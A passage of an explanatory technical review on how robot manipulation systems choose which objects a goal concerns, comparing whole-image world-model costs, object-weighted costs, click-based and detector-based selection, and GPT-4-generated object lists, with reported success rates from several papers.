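# Vision-language models choosing which objects matter in a robot's goal

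## What a robot's goal says about objects and what it leaves open

A robot that moves objects needs a description of the result its user wants. The user can give it as a photograph of the finished scene, a sentence, a click on a screen, a set of coordinates or a list of logical conditions ("the plate is on the table"). Each form leaves some details open, including which objects in the room the goal is about. Engineers have mostly chosen those objects by hand for each task. Some systems let the user mark them, and others use a vision-language model (VLM), which takes images and text and outputs text, points, boxes or masks, to make the choice.

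*Rearrangement* (Batra, Chang and colleagues, 2020) proposed a standard task for robotics research, bringing a room into a specified state, and described what each kind of goal leaves open. A geometric goal gives target positions for certain objects and usually none for the rest. A goal image, a picture of the scene as it should look at the end of the task, doesn't show where objects outside the frame should be, and it is a poor way to specify that one object should be inside another. Many different arrangements can satisfy a goal stated in a sentence.

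Those gaps come from goals that leave out information. A photograph used as a goal also includes details that don't matter. If someone photographs a kitchen counter to show where the kettle belongs, the picture also records the positions of the bread, the tea towel and quite possibly the robot's own arm, and nothing in it shows that the kettle is the object that matters.

### How a robot acts on a goal

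One way to use a goal image is to train a goal-conditioned policy, a neural network that takes the current camera image and the goal and outputs the next movement. In *Goal-Conditioned End-to-End Visuomotor Control for Versatile Skill Primitives*, Groth, Hung and colleagues (2020) trained one on simulated demonstrations in which an arm moves one of two small cubes onto one of two pads. Only the target image showed which cube to move and which pad to put it on. The network received a difference image computed from the current view and the target, which removes the static scenery but keeps the cube's old and new positions and the change in the arm's pose. Treating whatever changed as what matters works for choosing the object when the task moves a single cube, but it fails once something else differs between the two images for a reason the user doesn't care about.

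The other common approach is to plan by prediction. A world model is a learned model that predicts what the robot will see, or an encoding of it, after given actions. *V-JEPA 2* (2025) describes one such model, V-JEPA 2-AC, trained on about 62 hours of video of a tabletop robot arm. An encoder divides each video frame into a 16 × 16 grid of patches and gives each patch an embedding, a list of 1,408 numbers that represents what is there. To plan, the software samples many short action sequences, and the world model predicts the embeddings each would produce. The software then ranks the sequences by a planning cost, which measures how far each predicted outcome is from the goal. It resamples around the best sequences a few times, the robot carries out the first action of the top-ranked one, and the procedure repeats from the new camera image. In tests on real arms in two laboratories absent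 from the training data, the robot picked up and placed a cup in 80% of trials and a box in 65%.

When the goal is a sentence, the robot usually uses a vision-language-action model (VLA), a policy that maps camera images and an instruction to actions. *Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) explains that developers start from a pretrained VLM and fine-tune it to output actions alongside or instead of text. *Physical AI* (2026) lists three parts: a vision encoder that turns each image into a few hundred patch tokens, a language-model backbone that processes those tokens together with the words, and an output module that produces a short sequence of movements.

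*Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotics* (2025) restricts the term "vision-language-action model" (VLA) to systems that generate control commands directly, which excludes a VLM that only selects from a set of pre-trained skills. A VLM that advises a separate planner must pass on its choice of objects, for example as a list of names or a set of bounding boxes, which a person can read. In a plain VLA, any choice of objects happens inside the network and produces no such list.

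### The whole-image cost

Planning by prediction is the easiest place to see how an image goal treats objects, because the planning cost is an explicit formula. Mylonas and Spyropoulos (2026), in *Learning Latent Goal Costs for Visual World-Model Planning with an Expanding Curriculum*, write the standard version as a mean squared difference:

$$c(\hat z, z_g) = \frac{1}{ND}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j=1}^{D}\left(\hat z_{ij} - z_{g,ij}\right)^2$$

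Here $\hat z$ is the predicted embedding of the final scene, $z_g$ is the embedding of the goal image, $N$ is the number of patches (256 in their system) and $D$ is the number of values per patch (1,280). *DINO-WM* (2024) had already used this kind of squared distance for planning. V-JEPA 2-AC sums absolute differences instead of squared ones. Both distances are computed over the whole image.

This formula has no term for objects. A patch adds to the cost whenever its embedding differs from that of the same patch in the goal image, whether a mug, a shadow, a newspaper or the robot's elbow caused the change. The formula still weights objects in effect, though nobody chose the weights. Something that covers many patches, or whose embedding changes a lot when it moves, counts for more than something small and plain. Robot arms are large and the things they pick up are mostly small, so the arm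 tends to count for more than the object it is moving.

*DOCK* (Liu and Ding, 2026) measured how unevenly the cost was divided in simulated kitchens. It split each patch's squared difference among background, robot and manipulated object according to how many of the patch's pixels each covered. The background accounted for 64% of the cost, the robot for 33% and the object for 2.8%. The object had even less influence on the choice between plans, accounting for 0.31% of the variation in cost between candidates. The background's share may be large, even though the background mostly stands still, partly because this sort of encoder mixes information across the image, so the numbers for a patch of wall can change when something moves elsewhere.

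Sakib, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Horizon Planning with Latent World Models via Graph Anchors*, studied the same question by moving one thing at a time. In Meta-World, a set of simulated tabletop tasks, they shifted only the robot's hand by 5 cm and recorded the change in cost. Then they moved only the object off target, by exactly the margin at which the task counts as failed. In all nine object tasks, moving the hand raised the cost more than moving the object did, by a factor between 2.6 and 14. Robot patches filled about half the image and accounted for 72 to 79% of the squared distance. A linear readout from the same embeddings could locate the object to within the success margin, so the embeddings did contain its position, but the cost gave that information very little weight.

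Whether the robot's arm belongs in the goal depends on the picture and the task, and the formula has no way to specify this. *Representing Positional Information in Generative World Models for Object Manipulation* (2024) treats including the arm as a drawback, because a robot conditioned on a full goal image has to reproduce its own pose as well as the objects' positions, which makes the task harder. But in the pick-and-place trials with V-JEPA 2-AC, the experimenters supplied two intermediate photographs, and the first shows the object already in the gripper. Much of that photograph's purpose is to specify the arm's pose. Sakib and colleagues also found that matching the arm can help. Their whole-image cost solved none of 72 object episodes when the target was the final goal image, but it solved 65 when the target was a frame 20 steps ahead in a recorded demonstration, because an arm that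 copies a nearby recorded pose tends to carry the object along.

### The object-weighted cost

An alternative is to drop the patches and write the cost over objects:

$$C = \sum_i w_i \,\lVert x_i - g_i \rVert^2$$

The sum runs over the objects in the scene. For each object $i$, $x_i$ is the position where the plan would leave it, $g_i$ is its goal position, and $w_i$ is its weight. An object with weight zero does not affect the sum, so the weights specify which objects matter.

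Vélez García, Cazorla and Pomares (2026), in *Goal Sets, Not Goal States*, use an on-off version of this. They describe the state of the world as a list of $D$ variables (cube position, gripper opening, joint velocities and so on) and attach to every goal a query $q$ of zeros and ones:

$$d_q(s, g) = \frac{1}{\lVert q \rVert_0}\sum_{i=1}^{D} q_i\,(s_i - g_i)^2$$

The factor in front divides by the number of variables switched on. The robot succeeds if $d_q$ falls below a tolerance, whatever the values of the other variables. They compared this with the usual practice in their field of requiring the robot to reproduce the entire goal state. Averaged over simulated manipulation tasks and several learning algorithms, success rose from 24.5% to 55.0%. In simple mazes, where the state contains nothing irrelevant, success was about 47% with both methods. This is decent evidence that the irrelevant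 variables had lowered the success rate. However, the tests always supplied the right query, taken from the benchmark's definition of success.

A small example shows how much hangs on the weights. A user gives the robot a photograph of a desk. Compared with the desk as it is now, the mug has moved. The laptop stands where it stands now. A newspaper lies 30 cm from its present place. The robot has three plans to choose from:

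- Plan A leaves the mug 2 cm from its goal and pushes the laptop 10 cm.
- Plan B leaves the mug 4 cm from its goal and touches nothing else.
- Plan C puts the newspaper where the photograph has it and leaves the mug 20 cm from its goal.

Plans A and B do not move the newspaper, so it stays 30 cm from its position in the photograph. The costs below use distances in centimetres and a weight of 1 for every object that counts.

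| Objects that count | Plan A | Plan B | Plan C | Lowest cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mug, laptop, newspaper | 4 + 100 + 900 = 1004 | 16 + 0 + 900 = 916 | 400 + 0 + 0 = 400 | C |
| Mug | 4 | 16 | 400 | A |
| Mug, laptop | 4 + 100 = 104 | 16 + 0 = 16 | 400 + 0 = 400 | B |

Every row has the same photograph, plans and predicted outcomes. Only the list of objects changes, and a different plan wins with each list. Each list could be right for some user. Someone who tidied the desk, photographed it and wants it restored exactly means all three objects. Someone who just wants the coffee within reach, but would be annoyed to find the laptop pushed aside, means the mug and the laptop.

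The weights can also take intermediate values, and nobody could tell from the photograph at what weights the best plan changes. If the mug has a weight of 1 and the newspaper has a weight of 0, plan B is best until the laptop's weight falls below 0.12, when plan A becomes best. If the mug and laptop both have a weight of 1, the newspaper needs a weight of about 0.43 before plan C becomes best.

Someone or something has to set the weights. *Self-supervised Visual Reinforcement Learning with Object-centric Representations* (2020) notes in passing that if only part of the state matters, "we have to provide a mapping" from full states to the part that counts. In benchmark experiments, the designer provides it. In a working system, the user might provide it by clicking on pixels, or a VLM might infer it from the photograph and whatever the user said. Vélez García and colleagues mention a user,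 a planner or an operator as the one who changes the query, and their method runs identically for all of them. This is convenient for an engineer, but it also means that the method doesn't prevent a bad choice, since any set of weights produces a plan that is optimal under those weights, and the robot will carry it out.

### Selection, grounding and the rest of the scene

Setting the weights is one of several decisions that are easy to confuse. Selection means choosing which objects matter for the task. Grounding means finding the pixels of an object that somebody has already named or described. A third decision is how to treat the objects that were not selected.

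The output of grounding is often a mask, the set of pixels that belong to an object or region. *Dynamic Object Masks as Goal Representations for Visual Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses masks directly as goals. At every time step, the software produces a black-and-white image in which the lit pixels are the target, and the policy works towards them. In *Versatile and Generalizable Manipulation via Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning with Grounded Object Detection* (2025), the experimenters specify the goal object in text. Grounding DINO, a detector that finds objects from a written description, draws a box around the object, and the software uses the box to make the mask. The detector does all of the grounding, but the experimenters select the object. A better detector would place the box more accurately around a banana, but the experimenters would still have to decide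 that the banana was the object to pick up.

The lightest way to treat the unselected objects is to give them zero weight in the cost. A planner can still predict that a plan will shove the laptop, but the shove adds nothing to the plan's cost, which is why the planner chose plan A based on the mug alone.

A designer can instead require unselected objects to stay put. Batra and colleagues argued for this in scoring robots. Their score counts only tests on objects relevant to the task, but it falls to zero if the robot fails a "do no harm" test, which in its simplest form checks that nothing else has moved. Suppose the user selects only the mug, and the harm test tolerates a few centimetres of movement. Plan A fails because it moves the laptop too far. Plan C fails because it moves the newspaper too far, even though it puts the newspaper exactly where the photograph shows it. Only plan B can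 score above zero. A softer version, which gives every unselected object its present position as its goal, also favours B, with total penalties of 104 for plan A, 16 for B and 1300 for C.

*Does Latent Planning Survive Point Clouds?* (2026) gets a rough version of this default from its goal format. In its cube task, the goal specifies only the cube's target position, and a trained network fills in most of the remaining scene from the current view. A stay-put rule makes some selection errors harmless, since the laptop stays in place even if the goal doesn't mention it. But the rule also forbids incidental moves the job may need, such as moving the newspaper off the spot where the mug should go.

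The most drastic treatment is to hide the unselected objects from the robot, so that the planner or policy acts as though they were not there. This is a form of pruning, which means removing unselected objects from what a planner, controller or policy takes into account. For a policy that works from camera images, hiding an object can involve inpainting, which fills the removed region with invented background. Hiding an object goes further than ignoring it. If the laptop is missing from the planner's scene, the predicted outcome of plan A contains no collision, so even a planner required to avoid collisions would find none to avoid.

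### Wrong selections and clumsy robots

Selection can go wrong by omission, which means leaving out an object that matters to the user. If the user cares about the laptop, counting only the mug is an omission and leads to plan A. Selection can also go wrong by false inclusion, which means counting an object that doesn't matter. If the newspaper just happened to be there when the user took the photograph, counting it is a false inclusion and leads to plan C, which puts the mug 20 cm from where it should be.

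A wrong instance occurs when the robot acts on the right kind of object but not the one the user meant, such as a colleague's mug on the same desk. In terms of weights, this combines the other two errors, because the intended mug has weight zero and the colleague's mug has a weight it should not have. A wrong instance can also come from grounding, when the system correctly chooses "the blue mug" but the detector boxes a different one.

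All of these errors differ from dropping the mug. Misalignment here means that the robot pursues an objective other than the user's. The test is whether the user would still object if the robot's predictions were exact and it carried out its chosen plan perfectly. Anyone who wanted the coffee would still object to plan C. If the robot had chosen plan B and then fumbled the mug, the objective would have been fine and the error would have been in the execution.

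Researchers can come close to running this test in simulation by replacing the world model's predictions with the simulator's own computation of what each action does. Liu and Ding did this for 21 placement tasks in simulated kitchens. With the robot in view, the planner placed the object in 0 of 21 tasks when it used the V-JEPA 2-AC encoder, its learned predictor and the whole-image cost. With exact predictions, it succeeded in 3. With exact predictions and a cost based on the object's true distance from its goal, it succeeded in 15, so most of the gap came from the cost. The other 6 tasks failed even with the right objective, presumably because the search fell short or the planner ran out of steps, and choosing objects better would not fix them. The 0 out of 72 that Sakib and colleagues recorded also came from exact simulation.

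A whole-image cost reaches zero only when everything matches the photograph, including the mug. With perfect motor skill and enough time, a robot could find a fourth plan that puts the mug, the laptop and the newspaper exactly where the photograph shows them. That would satisfy a user who doesn't care where the newspaper goes. For that user, a false inclusion does harm only when the robot has to trade one object against another, as real robots generally do. More skill makes things worse for a user who wanted the newspaper left alone, because the robot is better able to move it to its position in the photograph.

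A more skilled robot does not make up for objects missing from its goal. If only the mug counts, a plan that sets the mug down perfectly gets zero penalty whether it leaves the laptop untouched or knocks it onto the floor.

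## The user points at or names the object and software finds it

A user can choose the object that matters by clicking on it in the robot's camera image or by naming it. Software then locates the object and tracks it while the robot moves. Several groups that built such systems also counted how often the robot handled the wrong object even though a person had made the choice.

### Clicking on a pixel and on its destination

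In *Deep Visual Foresight for Planning Robot Motion* (Finn and Levine, 2016), the user defines a pushing task by picking a pixel on an object in the camera image and the position where that pixel should end up. The user can add more such pairs. The robot plans with a world model that predicts future camera frames. Ten robot arms produced the training data by making 50,000 random pushes on hundreds of objects in bins. Nobody labelled the objects, and the model has no list of them.

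For each pixel, the model predicts the probabilities of where it will move next. The planner starts with all the probability on the clicked pixel and applies these predictions step by step. Each step shifts and spreads the probability, producing a map of where that point on the object is likely to be after the planned movements.

The 2016 planner chose the movements with the highest probability of bringing the pixel exactly to its goal. This gives little guidance when the goal is further away than the plan can reach, because every plan then has a probability close to zero. Ebert, Finn and colleagues (2018), in *Visual Foresight*, used the expected distance as the planning cost instead:

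$$c = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathbb{E}_{\hat d_t \sim P_t}\left[\lVert \hat d_t - d_g \rVert_2\right]$$

$P_t$ is the predicted distribution of the clicked pixel's position at step $t$, $\hat d_t$ is a position drawn from it, $d_g$ is the goal position and $T$ is the number of steps in the plan. If the model gives the pixel a 70% chance of being 2 pixels from the goal at some step and a 30% chance of being 12 pixels away, that step adds 5 to the cost. A plan that brings the object closer to the goal gets a lower cost even if the object can't reach it within $T$ steps.

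Ebert and colleagues asked users to click on pixels because the arm and shadows dominated the cost when they compared the predicted image with a goal image pixel by pixel. The planner often matched the arm to its position in the goal image and disregarded smaller objects. Sakib and colleagues found much the same imbalance in embeddings eight years later. The expected-distance cost includes only the clicked pixels, so a planner working in a cluttered bin can ignore everything else.

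For the same reason, clicking on one object does not protect its neighbours. To have the robot leave a cup alone, the user has to click on the cup as well and give its present position as its goal, and the planner then adds the two costs. Ebert and colleagues tested a task of this kind, in which the robot had to push one object without moving another that was sometimes directly in the way. On average across eight arrangements, the robot brought the target 10.6 pixels closer to its goal and displaced the other object by 1.5 pixels, in images 64 pixels wide. This protected the one object fairly well, but a user who wanted to protect a whole desk this way would have to click on every object on it.

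The click also marks a point in only one image, but the planner needs that point's current position each time it replans. On short pushes, all three ways of tracking the point gave 83% success. On long pushes, the robot succeeded 20% of the time using the model's own predictions of where the point had moved, 45% with a standard tracker, and 66% with a network that matched the current image to the start and goal images. The software judges matches by comparing colours, and Ebert and colleagues note that where several objects have the same colour, the network could point to the wrong one, so the robot may move the wrong object even if the user clicked the right one.

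Points also don't fully specify an object's position and orientation. A point in one camera image doesn't determine how high the object should be, so Ebert and colleagues added a second camera for lifting tasks. A single point on a mug doesn't determine which way the handle faces.

### Clicking on the object alone

In more recent systems, the user clicks on an object and a trained policy determines what to do with it. *VCA* (Kim, Jang and colleagues, 2026) describes one such system, built at the robotics company ROBROS. The user clicks on an object in the view from the robot's head camera, and SAM2, a pretrained model that outlines a clicked object and follows it through a video, produces a mask. The policy receives this mask along with images from the head camera and two wrist cameras, and outputs a short series of arm movements. It learned from demonstrations in which a person steered the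 arms.

The click conveys less here than in visual foresight because it gives no destination. In one task, two arms sort orange and blue blocks into bins of matching colour. The user clicks a block, and the robot puts it in the matching bin because that is where the blocks went in the 608 demonstrations.

Kim and colleagues tested the system on this task with four blocks of each colour on the table. They also tested it on a second task, in which a single arm picks one of seven rings of the same colour but different sizes and slots it onto a rod. They ran 100 trials in each setting, then changed the colour or shape of the objects or spread a patterned cloth over the table, without retraining the policy.

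| Setting | Blocks: success | Blocks: wrong block | Rings: success | Rings: wrong ring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As in training | 96 | 0 | 94 | 3 |
| New colour | 93 | 0 | 94 | 5 |
| New shape | not tested | not tested | 55 | 0 |
| Checkered cloth | 96 | 0 | 76 | 9 |
| Plaid cloth | 44 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The robot never took a wrong block in 400 trials. It took a wrong ring in 17 of 500, and it took no wrong rings on the plaid cloth only because it failed to grasp any ring there. An otherwise identical policy without the mask, which could take any object, succeeded about as often in the original settings (95% with blocks and 94% with rings). The mask therefore let the user choose the object with little loss of skill.

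In the original ring task, all three wrong rings were next to the ring the user had clicked. Kim and colleagues concluded that the mask mainly steers the arm to roughly the right place, after which the policy relies on the wrist cameras for the grasp. They had expected the mask to determine where the gripper closed. The wrist images carry no mask, so at close range the policy can't distinguish the selected ring from similar ones nearby. If that explanation is correct, the user clicked the right ring and SAM2 masked it, but the policy still picked up its neighbour. This error is less likely with well-separated blocks.

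In the block trials on the plaid cloth, the mask showed the policy which block to take but didn't help it find the bin. Bad grasps fell from 70 to 25 in 100 trials, but placement errors rose from 9 to 31, presumably because the robot now held more blocks that it could put in the wrong place.

Users can also change or cancel the target during a task. SAM2 normally expects all clicks before it starts processing a video, so Kim and colleagues modified it to accept them at any time. A new click overwrites the tracker's memory of the target and restarts tracking from the current frame. A reset command replaces the mask with an empty one. If the reset comes before the gripper closes, the arm stops, returns to its waiting position and stays there until the next click. Kim and colleagues observed this behavior but did not count how often it worked. The tracker also outputs an empty mask when something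 hides the target completely, so the policy would have to use other information, such as the camera images, to tell a cancelled task from a hidden object.

Kim and colleagues argue against naming targets in words because a description often fits several objects, and composing a better one takes time and effort, which matters in a factory or a warehouse. They open with a photograph in which some objects are circled, and ask how the reader would describe them and how long that would take. Their argument is persuasive for four identical blocks, which differ only in position, but the experiments do not test it. They built three versions of their policy that took text instead of a click, and all three behaved erratically. They suspected the small language encoder and the difficulty of training some of the designs, and left these versions out of the results. They did not compare clicks with a full-size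 VLA or time any users.

### Naming the object

Words have an advantage that Kim and colleagues do not mention. A click selects one object in one camera view, so it is useless if the robot is in another room. A description such as "the pink stuffed whale" still works there, provided software can find the whale.

*Open-World Object Manipulation using Pre-Trained Vision-Language Models* (Stone, Xiao and colleagues, 2023) describes MOO, a system that lets a robot handle objects that were not in its training data. MOO splits an instruction such as "move yellow banana near cup" into a template ("move X near Y") and object phrases ("yellow banana" and "cup"). It passes each phrase to OWL-ViT, a pretrained detector that finds objects from a description, and takes the centre of the resulting box. It then makes a blank image with one pixel lit at each centre, at a value of 1.0 for the first object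 and 0.5 for the second. The policy receives this mask, the camera image and the verb, but not the object names, so only the dots identify the objects in the instruction.

The detector runs only on the first frame because running it continuously would be too slow. If the object moves afterwards, the policy has to infer its new position without the detector.

MOO learned from demonstrations with 106 objects. With two to four other objects on the table, it picked up familiar objects in 98% of trials and new ones in 79%. When Stone and colleagues cut the training set to 18% of the objects, success fell to 88% on familiar objects and 19% on new ones. The detector was the same in both cases, so it can't have caused the drop. The policy needed practice with many shapes before it could use a dot marking an unfamiliar one.

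Stone and colleagues trained the policy on the detector's own dots, errors included, which should make it tolerant of those errors. In the demonstrations, a person steered the robot to the right object every time, wherever the detector put the dot. If the dot fell on the rim of a can, or just beside it, the recorded movement still went to the can. A policy that heads straight for the dot copies those movements badly, so it learns to use the dot as a rough guide and to look for an object nearby. If the training dots had been perfect, heading straight for them would have worked every time, and nothing in the training would have taught the policy to correct for errors.

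This reasoning covers near misses. If the dot lands squarely on a different object, the policy has no name to check it against.

A small experiment with misplaced dots is loosely consistent with this. Stone and colleagues ran five tasks, each with the dot in four places. The robot succeeded in all five when the dot was at the object's centre, in four when it was off-centre but on the object, in three when it was up to about 5 cm off the object, and in three when it was further away. Sometimes the robot reached for the dot first and then turned back to the right object. The researchers take this as a sign that the policy attends to what objects are as well as to the dot, but the policy never receives the object's name, so it is unclear what guided the robot back. Five trials per position are too few to settle much, and the positions differed only in distance from the target, so the results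 don't show how often a dot on another object would mislead the robot.

Stone and colleagues wrote descriptive phrases for the detector by hand, and some are less specific than the product names they replace. Their blackberry, pineapple and watermelon drinks all became "clear plastic bottle with white cap", so if two of these stood side by side, the detector couldn't determine which one the user had asked for. MOO also can't handle phrases that rely on position, such as "the small object to the left of the plate", which people tend to use when two objects look alike. For duplicates and clutter, Stone and colleagues suggest letting the user mark the object on a screen instead.

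### Training on a detector's mistakes

MOO suggests that developers should train a policy on the detector's real output. *Versatile and Generalizable Manipulation via Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning with Grounded Object Detection* reports the opposite result for a simulated arm that learned by trial and error. It compared a policy trained on exact masks, which the simulator computed from the object's true position, with one trained on masks from Grounding DINO. Training used five objects and testing used three new ones. A touch by one side of the gripper counted as a successful grasp.

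With exact masks in both training and testing, the robot succeeded with 89% of familiar objects and 90% of new ones. When the researchers tested the same policy with Grounding DINO's masks, it still succeeded with 90% of familiar objects. Its success rate on new objects was 82% when the target was alone on the table, 79% with one other object present and 67% with two. The policy trained on Grounding DINO's masks succeeded with only 21% of familiar objects and between 22% and 28% of new ones.

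The paper attributes this to masks that marked the wrong object and drew the robot towards it. The difference in training methods may explain why the same flaw did much less damage to MOO. MOO's policy copied human movements, which went to the right object even when the dot was wrong. A policy that learns by trial and error has no such examples and must learn what the mask means from the reward, which in this experiment depended on the distance to the true target. When the mask marks something else, following it earns little reward, so the policy may learn to ignore the mask before it learns to grasp anything. The two systems also used different detectors, and MOO computed its dots once per episode, while the software here made a new mask at every step.

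The drop from 82% to 67% probably came largely from the robot reaching for the wrong object more often. The paper attributes the drop to false detections, which become more likely as objects are added, but it doesn't count wrong-object errors separately.

*Dynamic Object Masks as Goal Representations for Visual Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, a later paper by an overlapping group, goes further and uses the mask as the reward too. The camera sits near the gripper, so the target fills more of the image as the arm approaches. The reward grows with the fraction $R'$ of pixels that the mask covers:

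$$R^{\text{mask}} = \frac{2}{1 + e^{-10R'}} - 1$$

With the mask reward, nobody has to measure where the object is, which makes training on a real robot much simpler. In simulation with exact masks, a policy trained on the true distance to the target reached 99.9% of objects, familiar or new, and one trained on the mask reward took about as many steps to reach its targets. But the formula rewards every pixel marked as the target, including those the detector marked by mistake. A pear that fills 1% of the view gives a reward of about 0.05. If the detector mistakes a patch of table covering 30% of the view for the pear, the robot receives 0.91 for looking at the table.

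Researchers trained a real robot arm from scratch to reach for a block, a baseball, an artificial pear or a pair of glasses. With a detector called Detic, the arm learned to reach the chosen object within 60,000 steps. With Grounding DINO, which produced many false detections in this setting, it failed to reach the objects because it pursued the rewards from those false detections. The user's choice of object was clear, but the arm was learning to reach whatever the detector marked, so more practice would only have reinforced the error.

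Grounding DINO did far less harm when it was not used in training. A policy that had learned in simulation with exact masks was run on a real arm with Grounding DINO's masks. It reached familiar objects in 96% of trials and new ones in 92%, although a trial counted as a success if the arm ended within 15 cm of the object. Across the two papers, the detector worked tolerably when it located objects for a policy that had already learned to use masks, but badly when it was used to train one.

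### Objects the user did not mark

Marking one object doesn't specify how the robot should treat the others. In the desk example, a user who clicks on the mug and its destination has in effect said that only the mug matters, which leads to plan A and a shoved laptop. The user may never have meant that the laptop was expendable, since they were only asked what to move.

A user of visual foresight can at least protect the laptop with a second click, but the policies that take masks offer no equivalent. Kim and colleagues condition their policy on one object at a time. MOO accepts a second dot, but that dot marks another object involved in the task, such as the cup that the banana should go near. How these policies treat all other objects depends on the demonstrations. If the operators steered carefully around neighbouring objects, the policy will probably do so too, but a user can't ask it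 to take more care than usual.

A policy that learns by trial and error doesn't even have careful operators to copy. In the reaching tasks with dynamic masks, the reward depends only on progress towards the target, so knocking over the baseball on the way to the pear lowers the reward only if it slows the arm or blocks the camera's view.

We can learn little about such damage from the published success rates. Kim and colleagues count a trial with the rings as a success if the clicked ring ends up on the rod. Stone and colleagues count a "pick" as successful if the robot grasps the named object and lifts it at least six inches. They say the robot should not interact with the other objects on the table, but their definition of success doesn't include this requirement. A robot could score 100% on either measure while scattering everything else across the table. There is no sign that these robots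 did so. If they had, the "do no harm" test that Batra and colleagues had proposed in 2020 would have detected it.

### One particular cup

Someone who asks for "my cup" means one particular object, but the words identify only a kind of object. In *Bring My Cup!*, Lee, Mo and Han (2026) supply the missing information with about five photographs of the user's cup. Their system works with an existing VLA without retraining it.

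At the start of an episode, the software takes the word "cup" from the instruction, and Grounding DINO draws a box around every cup it finds. An image encoder then turns each boxed region and each photograph into a list of numbers, so that the software can measure how alike they are. Each photograph votes for the box it most resembles:

$$b^* = \arg\max_{b_i} \sum_{k=1}^{K} \mathbb{1}\left[\, i = \arg\max_j \cos(e_j, z_k) \right]$$

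Here $e_j$ is the encoding of box $j$, $z_k$ is the encoding of photograph $k$, $K$ is the number of photographs, and the cosine measures similarity. The bracket equals 1 when photograph $k$ votes for box $i$ and 0 otherwise. SAM2 turns the box with the most votes into a mask and then tracks it. The software tints the masked region of the camera image, say in red, and rewrites the instruction "pick up my cup" as "pick up the red cup".

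The tint and the new wording are both necessary. A correct mask is of little use to a VLA if the instruction doesn't refer to it. In simulation with one robot, the full method succeeded in 62.7% of episodes, compared with 7.3% without the new wording and 15.8% without the tint.

Lee and colleagues also tried describing the object in words, which tests the case for pointing better than the experiments with blocks and rings do. They placed three similar objects, one of them the user's, in front of a real arm. The plain VLA pointed to the right one in 30% of trials, about chance. Text-based methods raised this to between 40% and 45%, and the tint raised it to 80%. When the robot also had to pick the object up and put it somewhere, it succeeded in 18.8% of trials with the plain VLA and 58.8% with the tint. Longer descriptions were generally no better than short ones.

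The comparison is somewhat unfair to language, though. GPT-5.1 wrote the descriptions from photographs of only the user's object and was told to leave out its position and surroundings. A person looking at three cups would mention what set theirs apart from the other two, or just say "the one on the left".

Lee and colleagues sorted the failures by cause and gave each cause as a share of the failures. Multiplying by the failure rate gives its share of all episodes:

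| Test | Cameras | All failures | Mask on the wrong object | Masks disagree between cameras | Mask correct, manipulation failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated Google robot | 1 | 37.6% | 4.9% | n/a | 32.7% |
| Simulated WidowX arm | 1 | 16.6% | 3.6% | n/a | 13.0% |
| Simulated Franka arm | 3 | 38.4% | n/a | 22.7% | 15.7% |
| Real SO-101 arm | 3 | 31.9% | n/a | 16.2% | 15.7% |

With one camera, the robot usually failed because it approached the right object but fumbled the grasp or placement. Better grounding could have rescued fewer than 5% of episodes. With three cameras, grounding errors accounted for more than half of the failures. The software identifies the object separately in each view, so it may tint the user's cup red in the front view and somebody else's in the wrist view, leaving the VLA with two red cups for one instruction. The classification has no category for cases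 where the software picks the same wrong cup in all three views, so the table doesn't show how often that happened.

The mask is on the wrong object in only a few failures, but in those the robot competently does what the user did not want. Sometimes the detector's box misses the user's cup. In other cases the box is fine, but the encoder rates another cup as more similar to the photographs, which can happen when they don't show the side that distinguishes the user's cup. SAM2 then tracks the wrong cup, which is tinted, and the VLA reaches for it steadily. Lee and colleagues had added tracking because identifying the object afresh in every frame made the target jump from one cup to another. Tracking prevents this, but the software doesn't use the photographs again, so an early mistake lasts for the rest of the episode.

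Lee and colleagues say an advantage of their design is that grounding errors can be diagnosed instead of going unnoticed. In their example, the detector finds no cup, and the software detects this and passes the image on without a tint. That check does not help when the detector finds three cups and the vote picks the wrong one, because the software still has a winner to tint. Someone watching the tinted images could still spot the mistake.

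## A language model lists the relevant objects in place of the user

An instruction such as "bring me something to drink water out of" could apply to any scene, unlike a click, and someone has to work out which objects would satisfy it. In *Learning with Language-Guided State Abstractions*, Peng, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2024) gave this job to GPT-4, a large language model, and to 18 people, then trained simulated robots on the results. Their method is called Language-Guided Abstraction (LGA). Their experiments compare a person's selection with a model's while keeping the rest of the system the same.

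### From an instruction to a mask

LGA starts from a camera image and an instruction. Software turns the image into text, such as a list of the objects in view and their positions. GPT-4 then selects the entries relevant to the instruction, and software converts them into a pixel mask with ones on the relevant objects and zeros elsewhere.

GPT-4 receives only text. Each prompt lists every object type and colour in the environment and includes a question about one candidate, such as whether the target object in the command could be a "bowl", or whether it could be "dark red". GPT-4 reasons step by step, then answers yes or no. The simulated environment has 29 object types and 81 colours and textures, so checking them separately takes 110 questions per instruction, instead of 2,349 for every combination. However, an object counts as relevant whenever its type and colour have both been accepted,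 so answers that admit a red heart and a blue star also admit a blue heart.

A policy then learns from demonstrations. A policy that follows instructions in the usual way learns by minimising

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{GCBC}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\lVert \pi(s_t, \ell) - a_t \rVert_2^2\right]$$

where $s_t$ is the camera image at step $t$, $\ell$ is the instruction, $a_t$ is the demonstrator's action and $\pi$ is the policy. LGA changes what the policy receives:

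$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{LGA}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\lVert \pi(\hat f(s_t, \ell)) - a_t \rVert_2^2\right]$$

Here $\hat f$ stands for the whole procedure that produces the mask. The instruction is used only inside $\hat f$, so the policy never receives it. If GPT-4 leaves out the object the user wanted, the policy cannot recover it from the instruction. MOO's policy didn't receive object names either, but it did receive the verb.

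It is less clear whether the policy receives the camera image. The main text describes a policy that receives only the mask, but the appendix and an earlier workshop version by Peng and colleagues describe a network that takes both. A policy with only the mask acts as if any object wrongly left off the list were not there. Adding the image lets the policy detect that object, although nothing marks it as the target.

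### Lists written by hand and lists written by GPT-4

The tasks come from VIMA, a simulated tabletop seen from above. In nine scenarios, the robot had to pick up a suitable object and place it on a pallet. In two others it had to rotate an object, and in another two, sweep an object aside without touching another. For each scenario and method, Peng and colleagues trained a new policy on 10 to 50 demonstrations and tested it on 20 scenes.

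In this experiment, the list of relevant objects determined the mask, and it also determined what the robot practised on, because the software drew the target objects for the demonstrations from it. The software then added a random distractor, and a scripted demonstrator performed the correct action. The test scenes came from a different list, the "true" set of relevant objects for each task, which the paper's first three authors had written. If GPT-4 left out an object from the true set, the robot might have to fetch that object in the test without ever having practised with it.

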